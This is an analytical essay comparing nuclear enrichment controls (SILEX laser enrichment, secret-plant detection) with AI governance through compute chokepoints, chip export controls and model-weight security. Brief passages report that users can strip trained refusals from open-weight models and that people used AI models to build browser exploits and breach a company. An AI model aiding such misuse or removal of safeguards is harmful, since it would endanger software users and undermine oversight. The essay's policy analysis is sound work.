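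Christopher Ford, a former US official, argues in the Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches* that a poor return on investment would not necessarily put off a government that wanted a bomb. South Africa made the uranium for its bombs by blowing gas through specially shaped tubes, which took about 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, roughly 80 times what a modern centrifuge needs.

### SILEX, from Australia to Kentucky

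USEC gave up the atomic route in favour of another laser process that seemed simpler and cheaper, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999). This was SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a molecular process invented by the Australian company Silex Systems. The details are secret. In 2001 the US government classified them even though they belonged entirely to a private company, which it had never done before, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*

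The rights to SILEX later went to Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a venture of General Electric, Hitachi and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco. In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed GLE to build a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. According to CSIS's *SILEX*, low uranium prices stalled the project, and in 2016 General Electric and Hitachi decided to leave. Silex Systems now owns 51 percent of GLE and Cameco 49 percent.

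GLE's new plan is to enrich depleted uranium, the waste from earlier enrichment. The US Department of Energy owns a huge stock of it, much of it at Paducah, Kentucky. This material still contains some uranium-235 that centrifuges cannot recover economically. In 2016 the department agreed to sell GLE about 200,000 tonnes. GLE began a large-scale test at Wilmington in May 2025 and said five months later that the results gave it confidence in a commercial plant, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025). It planned to make hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium by the end of that year.

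The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 16 months to review the Paducah application, two months less than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The licence covers up to 6 million SWU a year, almost half of what US power reactors use. GLE has started preparing the site and hopes to bring the technology to market by 2030.

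The plant could enrich uranium to as much as 8 percent, above the usual level for reactor fuel. By the SWU formula, uranium at 8 percent has already had about 80 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, compared with 66 percent for uranium at 4 percent.

### The physicists' petition

In November 2010, while GLE's first application was under review, the American Physical Society asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its rules so that every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence would have to assess how the plant might help weapons spread. It suggested three questions. Could someone easily alter the design to divert material? Could a country build and run such a plant undetected? Would any unusual components reveal the plant to governments that tracked purchases?

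Almost 2,400 people commented on the petition, nearly all in support, though most sent identical emails. In September 2012, 19 non-proliferation experts also urged a formal assessment before the commission decided whether to license the Wilmington plant, according to Seed Daily's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review*. The commission issued the licence that month with the petition still pending. James Acton called this "a tremendous failure of process" in Scientific American's *U.S. Grants License for Laser-Powered Uranium Enrichment*.

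The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the petition in 2013 and gave its reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It argued that a company's assessment would be of little use because companies have no access to secret intelligence. The State Department and other agencies handle non-proliferation policy, and they had already assessed SILEX in 1999, when the United States and Australia agreed to let the technology move between them. The commission's own rules already required licensees to guard their material and secrets. The commission also said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect.

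The point about companies is sound, but it only affects who should write the assessment, and a government agency could have written it. The 1999 study was also thirteen years old when the licence was issued, and it covered a transfer between two friendly countries.

GLE had commissioned its own assessment but kept it private. An expert who read it reported that it identified the "significantly greater technological difficulty" of lasers, compared with centrifuges, as the main barrier to their spread, and that three of its seven pages were author biographies. Acton told The National Interest that such a short analysis was "insulting".

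The commission declined to consider arguably the most important question in the petition, whether a successful plant would encourage other countries to try lasers, because it saw that as outside its job. In an article on the blog Law in Action, Charles Ferguson, then head of the Federation of American Scientists, said the most important piece of know-how, that companies now considered the method practical, had already leaked. Ford agrees that this news will renew interest abroad, but concludes that refusing a licence would do little good once the company had announced its success. His argument was stronger in principle than in the Wilmington case, because a company's announcement is much weaker evidence that the method is practical than a profitable plant would be.

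Critics also doubted that the benefits justified any added risk. Enrichment is only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. The economist Linda Cohen and the physicist Francis Slakey, who filed the petition, estimated that SILEX would save the average American consumer less than two dollars a month. The case for the plant now rests more on security of supply. The United States imports more than 70 percent of its enriched uranium, according to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. It has also banned imports from Russia, so a new domestic source is worth more than the saving on electricity bills.

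### How small could a secret plant be?

Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (2016) modelled a laser plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade and estimated the space, energy and skills it would need. NTI reports a 2016 estimate that a plant making roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Such a plant would fit inside an ordinary warehouse, and satellite images of the roof would not reveal it.

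The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for the laser enrichment plant at Wilmington describe a large commercial plant. The main building would cover about 600,000 square feet, with sections 160 feet high. The whole plant would be only a third to a half smaller than a comparable centrifuge plant and would use about as much energy. The concern, however, was that a country would hide a much smaller plant. A plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would do about 5,400 SWU, less than a thousandth of the work that the Paducah licence allows.

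The same correction weakens part of the case against lasers. NTI compares the basketball court with commercial centrifuge plants that cover tens of thousands of square metres. But a centrifuge plant built to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would also be small, like the hall that North Korea kept secret at Yongbyon.

Lower power use would also do little to hide a secret laser plant, because a small centrifuge plant already uses so little electricity that halving it would hardly make the plant harder to find. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the American Physical Society that laser plants would be easy to hide, while other enrichment methods use so much energy that they are easy to detect. His point about energy holds for gaseous diffusion, but not for small centrifuge plants.

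GLE says that its process needs fewer stages than centrifuges do, though outsiders have had little chance to check. A laser plant and a centrifuge plant that can each do 5,000 SWU a year need about the same time to do the same enrichment work, so the number of stages alone doesn't support some critics' inference that breakout time could fall from months to weeks. Fewer stages would save some time in rearranging the plant for higher enrichment. The larger danger is that a country might be able to add capacity more cheaply or quickly with lasers than with centrifuges.

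### Are lasers a new bottleneck?

A country that wants centrifuges needs rotors made of special steel or carbon fibre, which suppliers control tightly. A laser plant would depend more on powerful lasers and precision optics, which hospitals, factories and universities also buy. CSIS warns that a government could acquire many of these parts through front companies.

Robert Shaw, an export-control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told The National Interest that much of the equipment for SILEX might have to be custom-made, so an order for it would be a warning sign to suppliers. US law also requires an export licence for any item, even one that is not on a control list, if the seller has reason to know that it could help a weapons programme.

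Both could be right, depending on how much a country can make for itself. A state that had to order the finished laser from abroad would be exposed, while one with a good laser industry could buy ordinary components and do the difficult work at home. Snyder proposes regulating the laser systems that could enrich uranium to weapons grade. Without regulation, he expects them to cause concerns at least comparable to those about centrifuges today, according to Space War's *Laser uranium enrichment technology*.

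Besides the lasers, SILEX needs uranium hexafluoride, so a country would have to divert the gas from a declared conversion plant or build a secret one. Each pass enriches the gas only modestly, so a bomb-maker would still have to link stages together and keep them working. Some observers think SILEX may suit reactor fuel but prove too cumbersome at higher enrichment. Snyder treats weapons-grade enrichment as a serious possibility in the model, but outsiders can't settle the matter because of the secrecy around the process.

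R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge by itself, yet *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012) quotes him calling the 2012 licence a "watershed moment for nuclear proliferation". He expected secrets to leak and more states to become interested. But if he is right about centrifuges, a government starting from nothing would have little reason to choose lasers. Several countries have used centrifuges to enrich uranium in quantity, while no country is known to have enriched enough uranium for a bomb with lasers. Lasers would appeal more to an industrial country that already had laser specialists and wanted to avoid buying anything that looked like a centrifuge.

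### The secret experiments so far

South Korea and Iran enriched uranium with lasers without telling the IAEA. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had done so four years earlier. They made only about 200 milligrams, but enriched some of it to 77 percent.

Iran admitted its laser work in 2003, after the exposure of its centrifuge plant at Natanz brought in inspectors. It first said it had enriched uranium to about 3 percent, then conceded in May 2004 that the figure was about 15 percent. The quantities were again small. Iran told the agency it had stopped, but in February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that the country had laser enrichment technology. Iran would not answer the agency's questions about his claim.

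Neither country came close to producing enough material for a bomb this way, so the cases support the view that lasers are difficult to scale up. They are less reassuring about detection, because a few scientists did the work in laboratories, and inspectors in Iran learned of it only because they were already investigating something else.

The IAEA also described its experience with laser enrichment as "very limited", because no declared plant was operating under its inspection, and it warned that its guidelines for the technology were becoming obsolete. The National Interest reported in 2013 that the United States had left GLE's laser development and testing work off the list of sites it offered for inspection. Opening the Paducah plant to the agency would be an easy way to let inspectors learn how a laser plant looks inside.

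### Hard to do and hard to hide

New methods have weakened the natural barriers to enrichment before. Krass recalls in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that after the Second World War, when gaseous diffusion was the only practical method, people assumed that only the richest industrial countries could afford enrichment and worried much more about plutonium. Engineers later developed other methods.

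Refusing to supply the technology for a step works only while other countries find it hard to develop themselves. Suppliers can tell whether the refusal is working only if the step is also hard to hide. Diffusion plants were difficult to build and easy to see. Centrifuge plants are much easier to hide, though building thousands of centrifuges still takes most countries years. Laser plants would be no easier to find than centrifuge plants, so the main protection is that laser enrichment is difficult to make work, and that difficulty will shrink as civilian lasers improve.

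## What would a comparable step in AI have to look like, and is large-scale training one?

Large-scale training resembles enrichment in that it takes scarce equipment and a lot of electricity, few organisations can do it, and people can use a finished model without being able to train one. But the same training run produces both the benefits and the dangers of a model, and no fixed amount of computing separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

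### Five tests from the nuclear case

Suppliers have been able to sell reactors and fuel while holding back enrichment and reprocessing because those steps have five useful properties, though some have weakened over time:

- The harm needs the step. A country cannot make HEU or separate plutonium for a bomb without enrichment or reprocessing.
- People who want only the benefit can do without it. About half of the countries with power reactors have neither kind of plant.
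- Few hold it. Four companies do nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment.
- It is hard to do in secret. That was true of gaseous diffusion plants and is much less true of centrifuges.
- A measurable threshold marks the danger. Inspectors can measure enrichment levels and count significant quantities.

The first two properties make a step separable. Whether suppliers can withhold it depends on how many others have it, how easily they could hide it, and whether everyone can tell when someone goes beyond what is allowed.

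AI has several candidates for such a step:

| Candidate | What a supplier would hold back | What others would still get |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and large training runs | The capacity to train the most capable models | Finished models and smaller training runs |
| Model weights | Copies of the finished model | Answers from the model and research about it |
| Dangerous data | Material on, for example, making pathogens | A model trained on everything else |
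| Fine-tuning | The ability to retrain a finished model | The model as its developer left it |
| Hosted access | The whole model, which stays on the company's computers | A service that the company can monitor and cut off |

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) develops the comparison between training and enrichment most fully. Just as enrichment can yield LEU or HEU, training turns computing power into a model that falls below or above some level of capability. The match is inexact because a chip performs the work rather than being the material that goes in. The paper therefore suggests that a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

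They focus on compute because people can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, while chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and refuse to sell. In 2022, by the same paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose treating advanced chips much as governments treat bomb material. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose keeping chips secure, protecting model weights and adding technical barriers to misuse. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict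 what non-members can buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes letting a country import the most advanced chips only if it meets the standards of a new international AI agency.

### Does the harm need a large training run?

Training the most capable general models may take 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, an earlier model in the same series.

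Specialised models can take much less computation to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A similarly small model that helped design pathogens would fall below any limit meant for large general models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, tried to account for this by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for most other models.

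Whoever misuses a model also doesn't need to have trained it. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. A country that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can use them without repeating the training. So the worst harms may require that somebody has done a large training run at some point, which is a much weaker condition than having to enrich uranium for each bomb.

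### Can everyone else do without it?

In one sense, people can clearly benefit from AI without training large models. Hospitals and software companies use models they could not have trained, just as the United Arab Emirates runs reactors on fuel it cannot enrich. A country that gave up large training runs would depend on foreign developers, much as fuel buyers depend on foreign enrichers, but it could still use the technology.

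The problem with comparing large-scale training to enrichment is that a training run produces one model, which customers could use for peaceful or harmful purposes, while a supplier with an enrichment plant can choose to send its customers only reactor fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024) say in *AI and the A-bomb* that no narrow "mode" separates peaceful from harmful AI.

They overstate the contrast by saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. France and Japan reprocess to make reactor fuel, and most enrichment also serves power stations. But they are right about the product, because a customer cannot make a bomb from a shipment of reactor fuel without an enrichment plant, whereas one with a capable model may need no further industrial step to misuse it.

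Withholding chips is therefore a narrower safeguard than withholding centrifuges. It can stop a customer from building a more dangerous model than the one supplied, but it does not make the supplied model any safer.

### Do only a few have the means?

The chip industry meets this test better than the nuclear industry. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could monitor this production or halt it if necessary.

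Chips already sold are harder to control. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Export controls have also failed to keep some restricted chips out of China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, using their research firm's own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that each H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, needs about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million H100s, at least fifteen times the number Barnett says a leading model may take to train.

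The concentration may not last either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls it temporary, because Chinese firms have strong commercial reasons to catch up. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that American controls are creating the rival they were meant to prevent, and that controls on compute can work only by expanding to cover more and more of the digital economy. Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem when Pakistan turned to centrifuges after being refused a reprocessing plant. But a modern chip factory is much harder to build than a basic centrifuge, and Barnett notes that new methods of making chips have taken decades to mature. That should give governments some years of control over the supply of new chips, even if they have already lost track of many older ones.

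### Could someone train a model in secret?

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would draw about 31 kilowatts on average, less than 1/300 of that. Judged by power use, a large training run is much harder to hide than a modern enrichment plant. Belfield expects the difference to grow and says the largest data centres may need 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much as a city of a million people.

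After finding a data centre, inspectors would still have to work out what its chips had been doing. Unlike enrichment, computation leaves no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, so this would be much harder than inspecting an enrichment plant. Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

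Inspectors could ask for records of chip use, or have the operator rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records detailed enough to prove compliance could also reveal a company's methods or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Governments restrict access because they fear spying, which leaves the other side in doubt and leads it to demand more access.

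Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters. Governments could respond by lowering the size threshold for monitoring clusters, but they would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, supervising known data centres and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first as the threshold dropped.

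### How much computing makes a model dangerous?

Computing power is attractive to regulators because it is easy to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sets its limits in FLOP for this reason. According to the commentary, it would be better to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The treaty therefore uses compute, which regulators can measure in advance, as a proxy for capability.

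No natural quantity determines where to set the limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. According to the draft treaty's commentary, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a developer with 16 weeks would need 100 chips to reach the lowest proposed limit and 100,000 to reach the highest. Specialists also dispute the IAEA's significant quantities, but the critics say those are only several times too high.

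AI Frontiers adds that AI has no equivalent of acquiring a nuclear weapon. Even a crude one transforms a country's position, while a slightly better model is usually only slightly more useful. It concedes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could change this. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises a related shift in the policy debate. Compute began as a practical bottleneck for advanced research, but people came to treat it as a measure of how easily someone could turn a model into a weapon.

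The larger problem is that the same capability keeps getting cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today:

| Time from now | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
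| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the fastest rate, it would take two years before 16 chips could do the job in about three weeks. At the slowest, it would take about seven and a half years. A policy that is reasonable at the slowest rate could therefore be almost useless at the fastest.

Enrichment also became cheaper, because centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion plants for each separative work unit. But a bomb's worth of uranium still takes the same number of units, whereas AI researchers can reduce the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given capability.

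Developers can also get more from a model without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models, which is meant to cover this.

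### Is a moving limit still worth having?

Sastry and colleagues accept that any fixed level of capability will become cheap to reach, but argue that the most capable models at any given time will keep getting more expensive as long as larger training runs keep bringing gains. A few companies would then always be the first to build models with a new dangerous capability. Regulators could watch those companies, and everyone else could prepare defences before the capability became cheap.

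This reply is most convincing where defenders can use the better models, for example to fix software flaws before attackers find them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen is still dangerous when a better one exists, and the cost of training may fall before vaccines are ready.

Barnett would try to slow the fall in cost directly. Under the regime the paper analyses, governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a limit, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Few people can advance the most capable models, so outsiders might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, watching human researchers will achieve much less. Nuclear suppliers kept centrifuge designs secret, but they never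 had to stop the world's physicists from improving ordinary industrial methods. Restricting AI research would be a much bigger intervention, and would put a heavier burden on people who want only the benefits.

Daley would use the threshold more modestly, to have the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs so that neither surprises the other, without capping what either may build. Compute would serve as a warning sign, and could be useful for that even if it is an imperfect measure. The warning would have to come during training, because a finished model may already have been copied. Inspectors can calculate breakout time to decide how often to visit an enrichment plant, but nobody can make the same calculation for AI while the pace of improvement is so uncertain.

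Others would stop using a hardware limit as the main test. In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series written with a co-author, Hatz says AI lacks an obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent and suggests limits on capabilities instead. Developers could continue unless testing showed that a model had reached an agreed danger level. This rightly targets dangerous capabilities, but testing can happen only after at least part of the model has been trained, and it depends on tests that can detect what the model can do. Regulators could still use compute limits to decide which training runs to test.

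### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Supporters of the analogy usually start from the nuclear record. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants while only nine have nuclear weapons, and proposes a similar structure for AI, running from chip-making equipment to trained models. These numbers are some evidence that the nuclear approach works, but they are limited because most of the countries without nuclear weapons never tried to build them.

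In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress the physical differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software that companies increasingly design for mass use. They would rather learn from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees new medicines.

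AI Frontiers argues similarly that an export cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and that AI has no such input. Both critiques understate how hard nuclear control has been. More than a dozen countries have acquired enrichment technology, and outsiders have difficulty detecting a hidden centrifuge plant. Today's most advanced chips may be easier to withhold than centrifuges.

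The critics have a stronger case about the product and about what buyers lose if they are denied it. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can replace it with other sources. AI has uses across the economy, so buyers will resent restrictions more and have more reason to evade them.

Hatz's review finds the same objections throughout the literature, along with the objections that private companies lead AI development and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. It still concludes that the comparison is valuable, because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of failure, and precedents for ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very alike. For instance, the Soviet rejection of the American plan for international control in 1946 suggests that a country will not accept an AI agreement that locks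 in its rival's lead. The review covered only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so it was likely to find authors who thought the comparison worthwhile. Its conclusion also defends the analogy as a source of ideas and does not show that training could be a controlled step like enrichment.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most nuclear crises centered on disagreements about where that line was, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The record supports her. For example, American officials promoted reprocessing in the 1950s and opposed it in the 1970s.

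The lack of an obvious line in AI does not by itself rule out an agreement. But when governments argued over whether Iran should stop at 3.67, 5 or 20 percent, everyone could measure the same uranium and calculate how much more enrichment it needed before it could be used in a bomb. Negotiators who limited AI training to 10^26 operations would know how much computing a developer had used, but not how close the model was to being dangerous, and that could change within a year.

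## Are model weights like separated plutonium?

Like separated plutonium, model weights are the expensive product of a large industrial process, and anyone who obtains them can skip that process. Unlike plutonium, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal it in a container, but neither method has a close counterpart for a file.

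RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out the case for guarding weights above everything else a developer owns. By its figures, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the finished weights then needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture, the design of the calculation that the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

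| Property | Separated plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible; every kilogram has to come from a reactor | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Use | A bomb uses it up | Running the model leaves the weights unchanged |
| Size | 8 kilograms for a significant quantity | 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes for a leading open-weight model |
| Accounting | Inspectors can estimate how much is missing | Nothing is missing after a theft |
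| Detection in transit | Gives off radiation | An encrypted copy looks like any other large encrypted file |
| Ageing | Half the plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | No decay, but newer models overtake it |
| Still needed for harm | Metal parts, explosives and a working design | Chips, plus whatever the particular harm requires |

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Measurement error makes it hard for inspectors to tell whether plutonium is missing from a large reprocessing plant. If someone copied a model's weights, inspectors using the same accounting would find no loss, however good their instruments, because the original weights would still be there.

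Seals are little better, because an unbroken seal on a server shows that nobody has opened the case, but a copy can leave through the network cable. The nearest substitute is a log of every time a person or program reads the weights. However, servers running a model for customers read its weights constantly, so a defender has to find one illegitimate copy among an enormous number of normal reads. An intruder with enough access could also alter the log, which is why RAND's stricter standards protect the log in hardware.

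The size of the file does give defenders something to measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy an uncompressed model that size in about 12 hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying it would take 65 days, and customers could still receive roughly 170,000 words every second.

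RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail and seriously harm legitimate work. A network limit also wouldn't stop an employee with physical access, who could fit 5.6 terabytes on one ordinary hard drive.

The IAEA checks whether a state is diverting its own plutonium, while weight security is mostly meant to keep outsiders from stealing a company's model. If two governments promised not to pass their best models to their allies, inspectors could count every chip in both countries and still not know whether someone had sent a copy abroad.

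In this respect, weights are more like the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan stole from Urenco. However, Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges, whereas stolen weights can be running within days.

### What a thief still needs

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take at least 18 of them. That is far more than a home computer has, but a company or government could manage it easily, and it is a small fraction of the 100,000 chips that the largest training runs may need. Each copy of the model would need its own set of chips, so a government that wanted the model to do the work of thousands of engineers would need many more. Export controls on chips could therefore still limit what a government gained from stealing the model.

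How much more someone needs after obtaining a model's weights depends on the kind of harm they intend. Someone planning a biological attack would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. A hacker needs much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes researchers who used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The researchers turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. By contrast, a state with separated plutonium may still be months from its first weapon.

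Weights lose relative value as newer models appear, so a rival that wants to lead the industry gains little from a model two generations old. But a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can still find them after a better model comes out, unless the hospital has fixed them.

Old weights can even become more capable. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its earlier model, K3, much further and changing part of its design. Agent Arena estimates how much better or worse than average a model does in real users' sessions. K3 scored 0.9 percent above average, and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 percent above. Moonshot had already published K3, so anyone with the skill and enough chips could have tried something similar.

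### How well can a company guard its weights?

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting old software to bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover. Most have real precedents, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A strong defence against one route does not make up for a weak defence against another. For example, an attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server can avoid every precaution around the main one.

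RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only, with monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
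| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top level. Some thought the measures for level 3 would keep everyone out, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

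Commercial use makes the higher levels especially hard to reach. A government can lock plutonium in a vault for decades, but an AI company earns money from its weights only while they run on machines connected to customers. RAND's level 5 requires isolated storage except for weights in production use, which are the ones a commercial developer most needs to keep online.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its protection in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's own standard, which is separate from RAND's levels and was meant to prevent misuse and theft of the weights. That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign state. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

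In a 2026 revision of its safety policy, Anthropic recommended RAND's level 4 for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic argued that overall risk depends on what several developers do, so one company that stops to meet a standard alone may achieve little. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections.

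On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither was "even fully" at level 3, well below what it would take to stop China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). To improve, they would have to isolate systems, control suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could slow their research.

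Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection is fair against a precise rating, since many important controls can't be seen from outside. It doesn't affect the main conclusion, because Anthropic's own risk report in August had put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its protections. The report added that no leading developer met the standard of protecting against such attackers.

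Small groups can be a threat too. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company can be a first step toward reaching its weights, but it doesn't necessarily give access to them. AI companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

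Even if the weights were perfectly secure, a rival with enough chips could train a comparable model using stolen algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training work better. In a later study, RAND found 44 ways to steal these insights and judged that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organisation.

### Open release cannot be undone

Some developers publish their weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A supplier of reactor fuel can stop deliveries, and a country can ship enriched uranium abroad or dilute it, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers.

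Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that openly releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of an open model can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals, often easily. If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a closed model can block it for everyone, while the developer of an open one can only publish a safer version and hope people switch.

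The closest nuclear precedent for publishing model weights is the publication of reprocessing chemistry in 1955, which suppliers could never make secret again. They could still withhold reprocessing plants, but a published model is already a finished product. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) examines the legal side of this problem and argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

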